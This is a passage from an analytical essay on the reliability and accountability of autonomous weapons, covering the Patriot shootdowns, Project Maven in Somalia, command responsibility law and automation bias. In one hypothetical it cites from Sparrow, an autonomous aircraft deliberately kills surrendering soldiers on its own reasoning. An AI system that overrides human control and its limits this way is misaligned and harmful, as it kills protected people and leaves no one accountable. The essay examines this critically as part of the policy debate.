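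The US Air Force found this kind of mismatch in a targeting program. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, in remarks repeated by Air Force Times, that the program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. He explained that "we fed it the wrong training data." A rifle range is hardly more like a battlefield than those training images were, but soldiers don't depend on the range to learn what a person looks like from another angle.

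### One flaw in a hundred copies

An error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. If each of a hundred crews independently has a 1 percent chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, the group averages one mistake a day. A hundred copies of one program have the same average if there is a 1 percent chance each day that they meet conditions in which every copy makes the mistake, but then all hundred mistakes happen at once.

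| | 100 independent crews | 100 copies that err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no error at all | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | practically zero | 1% |

The copies do better on almost every day. Someone who cares only about the total number of wrongful deaths over a long war has no reason to prefer either the copies or the crews. But a commander who could lose half his aircraft in an afternoon, or a government that fears starting a war by accident, has good reason to prefer the crews.

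Neither human crews nor copies of a program make their mistakes entirely independently or entirely in unison. Crews learn from the same manuals and instructors and look at the same displays, so they can make the same mistakes. Copies in different places receive different inputs, so a shared flaw stays dormant in each until something triggers it. Many copies can fail together if the trigger appears everywhere on the same day, as with a faulty update or a decoy that the enemy has found to work. An enemy has to fool each crew separately, but a trick that fools one copy is likely to fool the others until somebody fixes the program.

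### Updates

After engineers fix a program, its old test results may no longer apply. A change meant to stop a classifier from mistaking tractors for tanks can make it miss tanks, or mistake something else for them. It helps that testers can rerun the old trials automatically, but those trials cover only situations someone has already thought of. Under the directive, engineers should be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly, and the weapons should be tested again after changes. In a war, there are only a few days for both the reprogramming and the testing.

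The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, provided an early example. Its designers expected it to shoot at Soviet aircraft and to move often, so it would run for only a few hours at a time. During the 1991 Gulf War the army used it to protect fixed sites from Iraqi Scud missiles. The software counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a small rounding error, which grew while the system stayed on. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock was off by about a third of a second, so the system looked for an incoming Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. The battery never fired, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

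An earlier update had contributed to this by putting a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the code and leaving the old one in others. As the mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992, the errors then no longer cancelled. Every battery running the software had the same fault. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli forces reported that the system lost accuracy after only eight hours of continuous running. The US Army warned its crews against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

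### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later the army took an improved Patriot back to Iraq. A few operators sit in a control van and watch radar tracks, which the computer has sorted into types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. In any other mode an operator decides whether to launch.

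Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait was descending towards a Patriot battery when the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond to what looked like a missile heading for their radar. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

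A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were meant to fit models worldwide, so they were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. The operators were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered threats in general more than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

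A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi missile site and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By most accounts, the false track came from interference between radars placed too close together. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a launch would take a deliberate extra step. When the false missile appeared to be heading for the unit, its headquarters told a battery to bring the launchers to ready. Nobody had ordered the battery to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it launched two missiles. They hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

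People and software both erred here, and the precaution adopted after the first shootdown contributed to the second. Training had also made the crews more alike. Operators who have all learned to trust the same classification tend to misjudge the same track, so their errors become somewhat more like those in the right-hand column of the table above.

A test before the war could have given little assurance that the Patriots would not fire on friendly aircraft. They successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some sixty Patriot units, so there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have misjudged a friendly aircraft. Two of those occasions ended in fatal errors, and by the arithmetic above, ruling out an error rate that low would take millions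 of trials without an error. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so in hindsight every aircraft the Patriots detected was friendly. When no hostile aircraft are flying, even an extremely accurate classifier can produce only false alarms about aircraft.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, wrote that tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified tracks, and that neither the software nor the operators' training had dealt with the problem properly. If he is right, testing found the problem and the army failed to act on the results. Today, a similar weapon would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review because it would be a supervised system defending bases against sudden attack, but the ordinary testing requirements would still apply.

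### The argument from operational risk

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can do its job lawfully in most conditions, and then asks what happens when it fails.

In his account, to control such a weapon the operator must be able to predict what it will do in a given environment, including where it will fail, and correct it when it fails. Prediction gets harder as systems become more complex, because nobody can test every interaction between their parts and the surroundings, so correction matters more. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person can step in. This depends on the task, the environment and the time between the failure and the correction.

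A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each attack and waits for approval. A supervised one keeps going until somebody notices the problem and works out how to stop it. A fully autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type may be doing so simultaneously. Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of an enemy hack, a software error or an unforeseen situation.

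A weapon that fails less often may be no safer, because each failure can cause more wrong attacks. Suppose a semi-autonomous weapon fails in 30 of 10,000 missions and makes one wrong attack each time, because the operator then stops it. An autonomous weapon that fails in only one of 10,000 missions, but makes 30 wrong attacks before anyone can intervene, does the same damage.

The argument depends on how good a fail-safe the person is. The Tornado was fired on even though there was a human crew in the van. A weaker version of Scharre's point still holds. People may well miss the first error, but they will probably notice wreckage and a dead crew, and they can stop before the next attack if the weapon is slow enough. The F/A-18 case shows that even this can go wrong when the correction is hasty and the automatic mode stays on. Waiting for a person may also make a semi-autonomous system too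 slow to protect anyone against a salvo of missiles. Scharre accepts that armed forces have to weigh this disadvantage against the benefit of a human fail-safe, and he prefers to combine people and machines wherever there is time.

He also based part of his case on brittleness, the tendency of machines to fail badly outside the situations they were programmed for, because they could not step back from their instructions and use common sense. He allowed in a footnote that a future general AI might adapt to new situations, but thought it would bring more serious problems. Today's large models do adapt to many situations they weren't specifically trained for, so the contrast with people is less sharp than it was in 2016. This makes a sensible response to the mattress truck more likely, but the copies would still share whatever blind spots the model had.

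### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scharre believes that better design and testing can make failures rarer, but that complex systems will eventually fail. This is Perrow's idea of the normal accident. It applies to systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. In such systems, small faults that are harmless separately will sooner or later combine. The Tornado case fits well, because it involved broad criteria, a dead transponder, missing codes and late radios, with a minute to sort them out. Perrow also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

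In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous and complicated systems for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and American aircraft carriers, where crews with an average age of about twenty land jets on a moving deck at night. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, keep spare people and equipment, train constantly and report small errors. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can stop a landing if he sees something wrong. The US Navy's submarines are another often-cited example. After the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy introduced a strict inspection and certification programme called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since.

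The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, even though this history should have favored the optimists, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better.

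The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Perrow's claim that an accident will happen eventually is compatible with any low accident rate, and the Berkeley group never said the rate was zero. But they disagree about what a record without accidents shows. An optimist counts the incident on the runway at Volk Field as a success because a person caught the error in time, while Sagan attributes the outcome to luck.

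For autonomous weapons, I find the more useful question is where the reliability would come from.

Reliability on a carrier comes largely from people who notice something odd and speak up, and from landing aircraft every day, which reveals mistakes early. An autonomous weapon removes those people from the moment of attack, and armed forces fight real enemies much less often than they land jets. On a submarine, more of the reliability comes from design, inspection and a refusal to sail with unexplained faults. An armed force could certify autonomous weapons in that way, but an enemy, unlike the sea, changes its tactics in response to improvements.

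### Testing more and correcting at once

Defenders of autonomous weapons have a good reply to much of this. Nobody can put a human crew through 3,000 realistic engagements, because the crew would tire and would remember the earlier ones. A program can run through a million simulated engagements without either problem, and testers can vary one detail at a time to find exactly where it fails. Engineers with a recording of the Tornado's track could also replay it thousands of times through corrected software, with slightly different speeds and angles, and then send the correction to every battery. Retraining the crews takes months, some of them will forget what they learned, and new people who have never heard of the Tornado will replace them.

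The reply is strongest where the simulation is close to reality, as it may be for missiles crossing open sky. It is weaker in a town, where the simulation will include cases like the mattress trucks only if its builders think of them. A million simulated trials can make the calculated bound very small without making it any more relevant to a real street. An update that reaches every copy overnight can also introduce a new fault into all of them. Armed forces could send an update to a few units first and watch the results, as software companies do, but the other units would keep the known fault for a while. They could also run different programs in different units, which would make errors less correlated if the programs really had different weaknesses.

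Both the replay and the cautious update require somebody to record what the software did in the field and learn from individual incidents. The American use of Project Maven suggests that this may not happen.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses software to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. It is a decision-support system. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, it reached an American special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. He takes that date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had been tracking American strikes in the country since 2007, so he could compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the last row follows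 by division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths goes with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over thirty in the later one, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

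Any of three other changes could also have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the Obama administration's requirement of near certainty for strikes there. His administration let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The looser rules also applied during roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old policy from the new one. A comparison with a similar campaign that had the same rules but no Maven would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have made one.

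The counts are also uncertain. Airwars compiles them from military statements, local and international news, social media and, as The Intercept (2020) describes, internal documents that journalists obtained. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put civilian deaths since the campaign began in 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces had confirmed, and at 244 to 407 counting every local allegation. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The comparison's minimum of 104 deaths in four years is higher than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the November analysis presumably includes some weaker reports.

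Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise. He concludes that there is no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support him. The data also don't show that Maven made targeting less accurate. But the programme was meant to find more targets faster, and if it did so in Somalia, civilian deaths could have risen even if each strike became somewhat more careful.

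Maven's early accuracy was poor. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30 percent of what they should have in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training data should have matched field conditions best, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Maven's integration lead called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. Somali civilians would have judged the risk differently. Armed forces seldom try out half-trained soldiers in the places where mistakes matter least to the force.

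On the night in October 2019 when US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, most American surveillance was watching the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost his right arm, and two friends who were driving him home died. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake, and it never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, the software made no error in the narrow sense, because there was a vehicle. Testers who measure how often a program finds vehicles would have scored this as a correct detection.

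Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so software that only finds or recommends targets largely falls outside its tests and reviews. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Testing the software before use would not settle how it performs afterwards. To find that out, the armed forces would need to know when they had used it. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific air strikes.

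## The chain of command

An armed force can usually tell who ordered an air strike, even when it cannot tell whether software played a part. The chain of command runs from each soldier through their superiors to the head of government, so every use of force should be somebody's decision, supervised by somebody else. When a machine makes the mistake, there are still superiors in the chain, but it is less clear what they can fairly answer for, partly because soldiers and lawyers use the word "responsible" in several senses.

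### Authority, accountability and crime

Authority is the power to give orders that subordinates have a legal duty to obey. Commanders delegate it constantly. A captain who goes to bed leaves the ship to the officer of the deck, who can turn it without waking the captain. A captain can also leave a program in charge, but the program has no duties. Unless somebody has programmed it to refuse, it will carry out a plainly criminal order that a sailor would be required to refuse.

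Professional accountability means that commanders answer to their superiors for everything their unit does, including things the commanders forbade. US Navy regulations call a captain's responsibility "absolute", and captains keep it when they delegate a task. The usual penalty is removal from command, which the navy can impose without proving an offence and which tends to end a career.

Command responsibility is a narrow form of criminal liability for commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. If soldiers kill a prisoner against their company commander's clear orders and she has them arrested the same day, she may lose her command, but she has probably committed no crime.

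### What the crime requires

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known definition. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
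- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know to be guilty of his troops' crimes. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities in the Philippines, where his troops killed an estimated 35,000 civilians. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, reads the commission's standard as strict liability, meaning guilt without proof that he knew. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand but spoke of a commander's duty to take the measures within his power. A tribunal at Nuremberg then required "a personal dereliction". When the US Army tried the commander of the company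 that massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, the test was whether he had actually known, and he was acquitted. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016, but its appeal judges reversed the verdict two years later, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

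So the crime is hard to prove even when the subordinates are human. If they are machines, the first element, a crime by a subordinate, is missing. A drone has no mens rea, the mental state that a crime requires. If it attacks a crowd because it classified umbrellas as rifles, it commits no crime, so its commander has not failed to prevent one. A commander also cannot refer a drone to a prosecutor. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, adds that the doctrine governs relations of authority and obedience between people, which a machine cannot be part of.

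The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because lawmakers designed it for human hierarchies, but later recommends the doctrine as a remedy that needs no new treaty. Under this proposal, commanders would be liable if they should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. That might be a good rule, but it is hard to find in Article 28 of the Rome Statute as written. The Statute also requires judges to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

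Command responsibility still applies when people misuse machines. If a launch crew knowingly sends a drone to attack a market, the crew have committed a crime as ordinary subordinates, and a superior who let them do it can be guilty under Article 28. A commander who personally launches a weapon may also be guilty, but as an attacker rather than through command responsibility. The doctrine does not apply when the machine errs and everyone below the commander has behaved lawfully.

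### The Fitzgerald collision

Professional accountability does not require a crime, and the US Navy applied it broadly after the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship. Early on 17 June 2017 the Fitzgerald was crossing shipping lanes near Japan while its captain slept. International collision rules required it to keep clear of three approaching vessels. The two officers on watch misidentified one, the ACX Crystal, and decided not to turn. They recognised the danger about a minute before the impact, which killed seven sailors. The navy's investigators found that the officer of the deck had not sounded the danger signal, tried to radio the Crystal or made the call to the captain that navy procedures required.

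The navy removed the captain and the commanders at three levels above him. It charged the captain with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance.

Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, changes one detail of the story so that the captain, as the regulations allow, leaves an automated system steering the ship when he goes to bed. The system misidentifies the Crystal and keeps the ship on course. Pyle argues that the captain should be as responsible as before. If the navy holds captains responsible for officers who may be distracted, moody or disobedient, she sees no reason to excuse them for a system that does what it was programmed to do.

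She thinks existing American military law offers several ways to do this. A commander who uses a machine to break the law of armed conflict is as liable as if he had used any other tool. Dereliction of duty could cover a captain who launches a system without understanding it, for example when it is likely to confuse hostile boats with the fishing fleet around them. Negligent homicide in the military requires only simple negligence, which is generally not enough for a homicide charge in civilian courts. If none of these applies, the navy can still remove a commander for "loss of confidence", censure him publicly or change its doctrine.

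Pyle acknowledges the limits of the criminal charges. The navy has had little success in prosecuting captains for their subordinates' actions. When a negligent driver killed six soldiers, an army review board overturned the senior passenger's conviction because guilt required him to have known that the driver was being criminally negligent. A prosecutor would need to prove more than a machine's mistake, and a system that learns might do things nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Pyle also thinks commanders should not be liable for errors within the range of risk that society accepted when it approved the system. After these concessions, her claim that the present framework is sufficient rests mainly on its administrative part.

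The comparison between a program and an officer of the deck is weaker than Pyle allows. A captain trains his watch officers, decides who stands watch together and influences whether a junior officer dares to wake him. According to Pyle, the Fitzgerald's captain was charged partly because he had failed to create a culture that could have prevented the collision. A captain has no such influence over software that a contractor trained and headquarters installed. He still has a duty of oversight, as Pyle replies, but he oversees only whether to switch the system on, in which waters, and when it must call for help. A machine might be better at calling for help than the officer was. If its instructions are to wake the captain whenever any vessel comes within three miles, it will do so even if it has misidentified the vessel.

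Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues more broadly for what she calls administrative accountability, which includes inquiries, non-criminal penalties and organisational reforms. Because it does not require criminal intent, it can deal with cases in which a prosecution would fail. She also expects it to create a group of government officials who know the rules and care about them. She admits that it depends on whether the bureaucracy is willing to use it. The Fitzgerald was a favourable case in that respect, because the dead were American sailors whose families could complain to Congress. By contrast, after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the secretary of defense withdrew the only letter of censure.

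### When nobody could have foreseen the error

In 1952, Vermont Royster of the Wall Street Journal wrote the classic defence of ending the career of someone who did nothing wrong. He was writing after the American destroyer Hobson turned across the path of an aircraft carrier and sank, killing 176 men. Royster called it cruel to hold well-intentioned men accountable, but he thought that sailors would stop trusting leaders who did not have to answer for what happened.

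There are other arguments for a strict rule. Officers seek command and know its terms. Superiors can rarely establish what a captain knew at the time. A rule that punished him only for problems he knew about would also reward him for not finding out. This matters a good deal with software, because he could leave the test reports unread.

These arguments assume that the commander could have acted differently. Suppose a ship's automated steering fails to recognise container ships seen from a certain angle, and a collision follows. If the manual described the fault, a captain who left the system on in a shipping lane was careless. If the manual contained only a warning that the system was untested in heavy traffic, she took a risk she could see, and it is fair to hold her responsible for the result even though she could not have predicted this failure. But if the navy had tested the system thoroughly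 in heavy traffic, found nothing wrong and ordered captains to use it, punishing her would be unfair. It would also be useless, because the next captain would do the same.

Devitt (2022), in a chapter on blame in human-machine teams, gives conditions that explain the difference. People are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. Misinformed people are not blameworthy unless they kept themselves uninformed. The captain whose navy gave her a clean test record and an order does not meet these conditions. Even removing her for loss of confidence would be odd, since the navy would have learned no reason to trust her less.

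She would still owe an account of what she did and why. Royster wrote in 1969 that such an accounting "can absolve as well as condemn". If it absolves her, whoever approved the tests and gave the order should give an account next. Pyle agrees that a commander may bear less of the responsibility, or share it, if a higher authority insisted on using the machine against her advice. An armed force is well placed to seek accounts further up the chain of command, because it always knows who the next superior is.

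Strict accountability may also discourage commanders from using a machine that would make fewer mistakes than their crew, if they are punished for what the machine does but never for leaving it off. Pyle gives the example of the Stark, whose automated weapon might have stopped the missile attack of 1987 if the captain had activated it.

### Sparrow's argument

For the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, the fact that nobody may be to blame is a reason not to use such weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. It was not malfunctioning. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument about who is responsible runs roughly as follows:

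1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible, fairly, for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it went on to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because a machine that really chooses its own targets is not carrying out his choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it would have to be possible to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
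5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use these weapons in war.

Sparrow supports the second premise by comparing programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do. The comparison works best when a system has learned a great deal since it left the factory, and badly when the programmers knew of a fault and shipped the product with a warning.

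On the third premise, Sparrow grants that armies could treat the weapon like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray. He thinks this becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves. The comparison also helps his opponents, because people who send children to fight can be held criminally responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. But it did not convict him of each killing the children carried out, and Sparrow could answer that no one is responsible for those killings.

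His fourth premise depends on what punishment is for. Even people who reject it seldom want to put the machine itself on trial, so most replies concern the humans involved.

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that Sparrow looks for one person to bear all the responsibility, when developers, political leaders and commanders could each bear part. People normally think about disasters with many causes this way. Dividing responsibility helps if each of them was a little careless, but if they all took proper care, as with the well-tested steering system, there is no blame to divide.

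Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. Devitt's advance control directive relies on a similar idea, with more attention to what the signer knows. An official who has accepted responsibility for a weapon will probably ask harder questions before it is used, and victims will know whom to confront. But accepting responsibility does not make her guilty of what the weapon does, just as a man who offers to serve his brother's prison sentence has not committed his brother's crime. She can, however, take on a duty to explain, to resign or to see that someone pays compensation.

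Other critics deny that the gap is new. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that weapons should be treated like bridges or medicines, for which society decides how much risk of failure it will tolerate. On their view, if a weapon falls short of that standard, whoever allowed it into use is responsible, but if it meets the standard and still kills someone wrongly, nobody is to blame, as with a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail. Pyle's exception for accepted risks has much the same effect.

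This last reply seriously weakens the first premise. Civilians have walked into target areas after the bomb was released, with nobody at fault, and few people think that such deaths by themselves make a war unjust. But part of Sparrow's worry remains. When soldiers shoot men who are surrendering, someone is to blame. If machines replaced the soldiers and occasionally did the same by mistake, the deaths would be accidents. There might be far fewer of them, and many people would happily accept that exchange, but the families of the dead would have less chance of seeing anyone held to account.

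### Operators who trust the machine

Governments usually try to avoid this problem by having a person approve each attack. That person can be held responsible, and is also supposed to catch the machine's errors. Automation bias makes those errors harder to catch, because it leads people to miss a problem when the machine did not flag it and to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 study in which students did a simulated flying task. Students with a very reliable but imperfect computerised aid did worse on the events it got wrong than students with no aid, even though their other instruments were always correct and they had been told so.

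Students are not trained officers, and people do not always defer to machines. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human adviser. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat, while those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much. Trained crews have also erred in both directions. The Patriot crew in 2003 believed a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes misread or ignored correct altitude figures.

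The Lieber Institute's article cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza spent an average of 20 seconds approving each software-suggested target, and it attributes a 10 percent error rate to these hurried checks. In the original reporting, which +972 Magazine published in 2024, 10 percent was the software's own error rate, and the army knew about it before relying on the software. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that analysts had to verify targets independently. If the reported figures are right, a reviewer working without a break would approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong. +972's sources said the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man, which would catch very few of those errors.

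A reviewer in that position may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut. Many accounts still blamed operator error.

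The people in a crumple zone are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, although its software had failed to recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle and its engineers had disabled the car's emergency braking. The driver was careless, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

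Armed forces do not always blame the person nearest the machine. No one on the Vincennes faced discipline, and after the Fitzgerald collision the navy blamed both the watch officers and their superiors. The tradition of holding commanders absolutely accountable gives the operator some protection, because the navy cannot settle the matter by blaming only whoever pressed the button.

### Measuring an operator's influence

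Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much difference an operator makes. They measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual effect on outcomes, as opposed to duty or guilt. For a system that classifies objects and leaves the decision to attack to a person, the formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

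Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is the outcome, attack or no attack. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as the sum of −p log₂ p over outcomes with probabilities p. H(Z) is an observer's initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's classification. The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty that only the human can account for. In a more complicated system, Y stands for everything the automation senses, infers and recommends.

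Suppose a machine scans 100 objects and flags 20 as targets. The operator approves all 20 and attacks nothing else. The chance of attack for a random object is 0.2, so H(Z) is 0.72 bits. Anyone who knows the machine's output also knows the outcome, so H(Z | Y) is zero, and so is the operator's measured responsibility. He had full authority to refuse every attack, but the results would have been the same if approval had been automatic.

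If he rejects five of the 20 flags, his share rises to about 27 percent. The last row of the table shows an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin for each object:

| What the operator does | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 0.72 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects 5 of the 20 flags | 0.61 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Tosses a coin for all 100 objects | 1 | 1 | 100% |

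The score does not show whether an operator used good judgment or was careless. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets full marks, while one who studies every flag for an hour and finds that the machine was always right gets zero.

The more surprising results are for an ideally rational operator, who knows how good the machine is and combines its advice with his own observations as well as possible. In Douer and Meyer's main example, one object in five is a target. The human share falls below 20 percent if the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. When the two are equally good, the human share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are very good and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor. The low shares reflect a sensible decision to defer to a much better machine,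 not automation bias.

The human share also rises if the operator and the designers disagree about values. An operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers thought it was will overrule even a much better machine fairly often. In one example, large differences in values raised the human share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. That is an argument for choosing reviewers who are more cautious than the software, though they will also let more real targets go.

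Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because it may make someone answerable for outcomes they have no real influence over. Their calculation probably overstates the human's influence, since it leaves out time pressure and assumes that the operator sees evidence independent of the machine's, whereas many operators look at a screen fed by the same sensors. The formula also counts thresholds that engineers chose and settings that a commander approved as automation, so a score of zero for the operator does not measure the influence of those people. If the operator's score is close to zero, an inquiry should focus mostly on the people who chose the settings.

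### Two attacks in Ukraine

In 2026 journalists reported two attacks in which drones seem to have chosen their own targets, with no operator approving the final choice. The evidence for the two attacks differs a good deal.

The earlier attack, near Bakhmut in mid-2024, became public only in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The main source is Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described a single trial in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Nobody watched what the drones did next. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and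 the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The front line was under constant fire, so the men could have died in some other way. Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible, but it rests on an inference about his own company's product, which he has an interest in selling.

If it is true, the deaths may well have been lawful, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets. Whoever decided that only enemy soldiers were in the area bears the most responsibility, because the drones were to attack whatever they found there. That person was presumably an officer. Kokhanovskyy is outside the chain of command. If one of the soldiers had been wounded or trying to surrender, the officer would probably never have found out.

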